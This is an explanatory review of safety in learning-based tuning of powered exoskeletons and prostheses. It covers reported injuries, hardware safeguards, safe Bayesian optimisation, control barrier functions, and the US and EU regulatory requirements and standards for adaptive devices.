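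Screening doesn't catch everyone at risk. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heel bones within three sessions, although an experienced physiotherapist had done the screening. The same study cites a review that put the incidence of fractures at 3.4%.

Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting*. They reviewed 546 sessions by 33 people with paralysis from the neck or upper chest down and found one adverse event, a case of low blood pressure with dizziness and fatigue. Wandercraft, which makes Atalante, sponsored the study. The group was also small. If 3.4% of users break a bone, about a third of groups this size would have no fractures.

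Skin damage is more common. The review *Risk and adverse events related to lower limb exoskeletons* found it across studies and devices, and noted that researchers often dismissed it as minor. Previnaire and colleagues cite research attributing 60% of skin damage to poor alignment between the device and the body. But some of the risk comes from walking in any rigid frame. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, people had 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with a powered exoskeleton and 31 in 100 with unpowered leg braces.

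The problems stroke patients have when training with wearable devices are mostly mild ones, such as skin redness and muscle fatigue. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* reports that these occur most often when people first wear the device or after training becomes more intense. Tuning sessions often involve both conditions, since the wearer is new to the device and its assistance keeps changing.

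Published studies probably undercount injuries. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covered 87 studies, and only 36 of them gave any information on adverse effects.

People with prosthetic legs face a high risk of falling even when nobody is adjusting the device. *Can microprocessor knees reduce the disparity in trips and falls risks* reports that up to 53% of people with a below-knee prosthesis and 66% of those with an above-knee prosthesis fall each year. About half of those who fall report an injury that needs medical care, according to *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users*. Able-bodied volunteers are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a setting makes someone trip. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) cites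 experiments in which people wearing unpowered prosthetic knees fell in 54% of 24 induced stumbles, while able-bodied people fell in none of 190.

### Harm from the algorithm itself

None of these records links an injury to a learning algorithm. The closest cases involve settings or software. One FDA report is classed as "use of incorrect control/treatment settings". *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a study in which two people had three falls between them because of errors in programming the exoskeleton, and an overhead tether caught them each time. A third person fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches.

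The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that learning is safe, because few people have worn a device while an algorithm searched for their best setting, and most of them were healthy. Suppose 60 people had done so without an injury. If the true risk were 5% per person, there would still be a nearly 5% chance that none of them would be hurt. Injuries caused by learning are also hard to find in the FDA's categories, which don't distinguish a bad setting chosen by an algorithm from one chosen by a clinician.

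### Harness, helper and stop button

A harness catches the wearer once a fall has begun, and a force sensor in it can show how serious the fall was. King and colleagues used such a sensor and counted a fall when the harness's support added up to at least half the person's body weight for one second. But a harness cannot prevent fractures like those in Spungen's trial, which happened without a fall.

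At home, a companion often takes the place of the harness. The FDA requires a trained companion for anyone using a personal exoskeleton of the kind Spungen and colleagues tested, which limits how much people can use the device. Participants explained why they had not used it on 403 occasions, and in 44% of these the reason was that no companion was available.

Even in a clinic, safety can depend on an operator holding the exoskeleton. In April 2025, Wandercraft warned that its Atalante X, a commercial model of the exoskeleton from the gait studies, could lose its balance sideways and let the patient fall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) covers three devices in the United States and lists use error as the cause. Wandercraft promised more training and told operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session until they received it.

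A stop button is useful when the wearer feels uneasy, but it comes too late for a single bad push, because someone who takes half a second to react has already completed nearly half a stride. Stopping can also be dangerous. A light hip exoskeleton can simply cut its power, but on an 80-kilogram machine that holds up a paralysed person, the button must first bring the machine to a stable standing position. The FDA lists an unexpected stop among the malfunctions that makers must guard against.

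### Limits the algorithm cannot change

Faster protection has to come from the device. In their survey of exoskeleton assistance, Liu and colleagues describe two levels of control. A high-level controller sets the target torque or movement, and a low-level controller drives the motors to produce it. If the low-level controller caps the torque at 12 newton metres, the motors produce 12 even if the learning algorithm leads the high-level controller to request 20.

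A cap of this kind doesn't prevent badly timed torque. Twelve newton metres may help the leg forward at one moment and trip the wearer a quarter of a stride later, so the controller needs to respond to what the leg is doing. In the powered knee that King and colleagues tested, sensors detect the jolt when the foot hits an obstacle. The controller follows the leg's motion for another 20 milliseconds, then either lifts the foot over the obstacle or lowers it quickly and stiffens the knee to take the body's weight. Three people with above-knee amputations tried it, and the knee no longer buckled when they stumbled. Two improved consistently on the other measures, and the third had mixed results.

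In the Power Knee study, Liu and colleagues kept the algorithm from controlling the motor directly by leaving Össur's own software in charge of the joint. With their 15% cap on each change, crossing a setting's whole range takes at least seven updates, or about 42 strides, which gives the wearer and the experimenters time to notice a problem.

But the cap limits only the change from one setting to the next, and each trial began with randomly chosen values. Both stumbles happened early, when the knee's settings were still close to those values. The same cap would be much more useful if each trial started from a setting that the wearer had already walked with safely.

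Setting a separate range for each parameter can also allow unsafe combinations. A strong push may be safe at the right time, and a late push may be safe if it is weak, but a strong late push may be neither comfortable nor safe. In their stroke study, Choe and colleagues prevented such combinations by making the limit on strength depend on the timing. This takes extra measurements, and with six parameters nobody could measure the entire boundary of the safe region in advance.

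### Learning which gaits to avoid

ROIAL, the algorithm that maps a wearer's preferences on Atalante, learns part of this boundary during the search. Li and colleagues divided the ranges of the four gait parameters into steps that gave 1,750 possible gaits. The lowest of the four ratings, "very bad", covered gaits that felt unsafe as well as very uncomfortable ones. The search works as follows:

1. The wearer walks with a random gait and rates it.
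2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to all the ratings and comparisons so far.
3. It draws 500 of the 1,750 gaits at random, which keeps the calculation short.
4. It removes the gaits that it estimates to be very bad.
5. From the rest, it picks the gait whose rating, together with a comparison with the previous gait, should provide the most information.
6. The wearer walks with this gait, rates it and, if they wish, compares it with the previous one. The algorithm then returns to the second step.

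In the fourth step, a gait stays on the list if

*m* + λ*s* > *b*₁

As in the confidence-bound rule, *m* is the expected utility and *s* its standard deviation, while *b*₁ is the border between "very bad" and "bad". λ sets how cautious the search is. In the experiments it was 0.45, which favors keeping uncertain gaits. Under the model's bell curve, a gait can stay on the list with up to a 67% chance of being very bad.

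Li and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider an occasional bad gait tolerable. Their simulations suggest that a more cautious search would have tried fewer bad gaits and predicted preferences about as well as an unrestricted one. The more cautious setting, λ = −0.45, rejects any gait with more than a 33% chance of being very bad.

Three able-bodied people each walked with 40 gaits. The algorithm learned from the first 30 and predicted the ratings of the last ten. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating, but random guesses would be that close about two-thirds of the time if ratings were evenly spread. An error of one category can also matter for safety, because it can confuse "bad" with "very bad". The model predicted that none of the last ten gaits would be very bad, so the test can't show how many acceptable gaits it had wrongly ruled out.

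Li and colleagues had already calculated that every gait on ROIAL's list was dynamically stable, so the ratings mainly helped avoid discomfort and fear rather than falls. They want to repeat the study with people who have complete paraplegia, the group Atalante is for. Many of them cannot feel their legs, so they might give a good rating to a gait that cracked a heel bone.

### Starting from a safe setting

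Safe Bayesian optimisation reverses the benefit of the doubt. The experimenters choose a safety score that the device can measure, such as how far the foot clears the ground, and a limit it must not fall below. The search starts from a setting known to be safe and tries another only if

*m* − κ*s* > limit

Here *m* is the model's estimate of the safety score and *s* is the uncertainty in that estimate. Each new measurement reduces the uncertainty for nearby settings, so the region of settings that pass this test can grow.

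Suppose an ankle push that peaks at 52% of the stride has a measured safety score of 1, and the minimum safe score is 0. Untried settings start with an expected score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With κ at 2, a length scale of 4.5 percentage points and no measurement error, the search may move the peak by up to 2.1 points in either direction. A setting at that distance has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

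This figure depends on the length scale. If the experimenters assume 9 points when the true value is 4.5, the search may move the peak by 4.2 points. The model still gives a 2.3% chance that the setting is unsafe, but the real chance is 20%. The guarantee also requires a safe starting point and a correct estimate of the measurement noise. It needs an absolute score too, so pairwise comparisons alone are not enough.

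The standard method also assumes that a setting's safety score stays the same, but wearers change as they tire and learn. A push that left plenty of ground clearance in the first ten minutes may leave too little once the wearer is tired and lifts the foot less, yet the model would still count the early measurement as strong evidence. Giving older measurements less weight would help, but the safe region would then shrink unless the wearer kept repeating settings. With practice, the wearer may also learn to handle a setting that the search continues to exclude.

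Caution can also keep a search from finding good settings. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, point out that worst-case assumptions can make a search treat good settings as catastrophically unsafe. A search that moves only through settings judged safe also can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better one.

### A filter between the controller and the motor

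The methods so far decide which setting to try. A control barrier function works within each step, while the device is moving. It is a formula *h* that is positive while the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The controller must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. Suppose *h* is the number of degrees a knee can still straighten before it reaches its limit, and α is 5 per second. With 10 degrees left, the knee may straighten at up to 50 degrees per second. With 2 degrees left, it must slow to 10 degrees per second or less, and at the limit it must stop. A safety filter checks the controller's command against this rule and, if necessary, changes it just enough to comply.

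Cosner and colleagues combined such a filter with preference learning on a four-legged robot. The filter has adjustable margins for sensor errors and outside disturbances. Wide margins keep the robot safe but make it move poorly, while narrow ones may let it get too close to danger. A person compared the robot's runs and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and a version of LineCoSpar used this feedback to find a good balance. Like ROIAL, this version removes options it estimates to be unsafe. In 50 simulated searches, it tried fewer unsafe options than standard LineCoSpar and found the best one almost as accurately. The team also tested the method on the real robot, in the laboratory and outdoors.

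This approach is attractive for wearable devices because the filter would enforce its safety limits whatever the wearer preferred, and the wearer's answers would only decide how the device behaves within those limits. But nobody wore the robot in this study, and "unsafe" meant that a run was undesirable rather than catastrophic.

The guarantee also depends on a model of how the system moves. For example, *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) assumes that the motor's command affects the motion in direct proportion. In an exoskeleton, much of the motion comes from the wearer's muscles, which the controller neither commands nor predicts well. Engineers can treat the wearer's effect as a disturbance. If that disturbance stays within a known limit, *h* may drop below zero, but only by a limited amount. A wearer who panics and stiffens both legs may cause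 a disturbance beyond that limit, but a safety margin wide enough for the worst case might leave the device unable to help.

Finding a valid formula is also hard. The knee example is simplified because a motor's torque directly changes the knee's acceleration, and only indirectly its angle. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, identify such indirect control as one of the main difficulties. They start with a cautious hand-made function and train a neural network to extend it. The learned function isn't guaranteed to keep the system safe during training, so a second controller has to do that. They tested this method on two simple systems, one of them a ball on a beam. No barrier function protects against a harm that its formula leaves out, such as pressure on the skin.

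### What US rules ask for

A 2015 FDA order put powered lower-extremity exoskeletons in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and they remain there. The order followed an application for ReWalk, the first exoskeleton in this category. Before selling a new one, the maker must usually show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Atalante X this way in October 2025. According to Wandercraft (2025), that clearance extended the device's use to people with multiple sclerosis and high-level spinal cord injuries.

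The order covers prescription devices worn over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes. It therefore doesn't apply to prostheses, or to exoskeletons that only help healthy people walk or lift. Most preference searches have used one of these two excluded types of device.

The order requires makers of the devices it covers to validate the software, analyse its hazards and test the device's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions. They must also run clinical tests, train users and their companions, and explain every available program and how to set it.

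The order does not mention learning, but a maker would find its requirements hard to meet with a controller that keeps changing. Four hip timings alone give about 10,000 distinguishable combinations, far too many to test on patients. The maker would have to show that fixed limits keep all of them safe, or test the most dangerous combinations at the edge of the range. An unsupervised search at home would also need clinical evidence from homes, because the tests must reflect the level of supervision and the surroundings in which people will use the device.

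The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, published in December 2024, covers AI software that changes after sale. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically or that differ from patient to patient. The guidance is not binding, but since 2022 US law has given the FDA the power to authorise these plans.

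An exoskeleton's plan might let the algorithm adjust peak torque and timing for each wearer within a tested range. It could require a new setting to beat the old one in a blind comparison and pass a balance test, and require the device to return to the old setting if the new one fails either test. The plan would not cover raising the torque limit, and offering the device to a new group of patients would generally need a new application.

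It is less clear whether every personal adjustment counts as a change to the device. A prosthetist who raises a setting within its approved range is using the product as intended, and a fixed algorithm that does the same is arguably no different. There is a stronger case that the maker changes the device by retraining a shared reward model on data from many wearers, because the same answers from a new patient could then lead to a different setting.

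### European law and technical standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires devices with software to perform reliably and repeatably. Makers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products and manufacturers, though most devices in the lowest risk class are exempt. Makers must tell this body about substantial changes they plan. They must also monitor their products after sale, which for a learning device would mean recording the settings it chose as well as any injuries.

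The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, so whether these duties apply to a learning controller depends on the device's risk class. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices; the Act set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

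Two of the Act's provisions concern systems that keep learning after sale. The first, like the FDA's guidance, allows changes that the maker defined in advance and included in the original assessment, but it requires a new assessment for other substantial changes. The second requires makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. A preference search can easily create this kind of feedback loop, because wearers cannot correct a wrong prediction about settings they never try. Occasionally testing a setting that the model rates poorly would break the loop, but would also expose the wearer to more settings that may be bad.

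The review *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* described industry standards for these exoskeletons as still to be developed. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 80601-2-78, which covers medical robots for rehabilitation, including exoskeletons. It excludes prosthetic limbs, which are covered by ISO 22523. ISO 13482 covers robots for non-medical personal assistance.

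The US application for an earlier version of Atalante X relied on more general standards. Innolitics' *K232077* (2023) lists standards for electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and the safety of materials that touch the skin, along with IEC 62304, which governs how companies develop and maintain medical software. Under IEC 62304, a company must assess, approve and test software changes. The standard is written for changes made by developers, so the maker of a learning device must decide which learned numbers count as software and which are patient settings.

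A maker can define changes in advance when a device searches over four timings with fixed limits. Doing so would be much harder for the language-model agent that rewrites an exoskeleton's control code between trials, because the maker cannot list beforehand what the new code will do.
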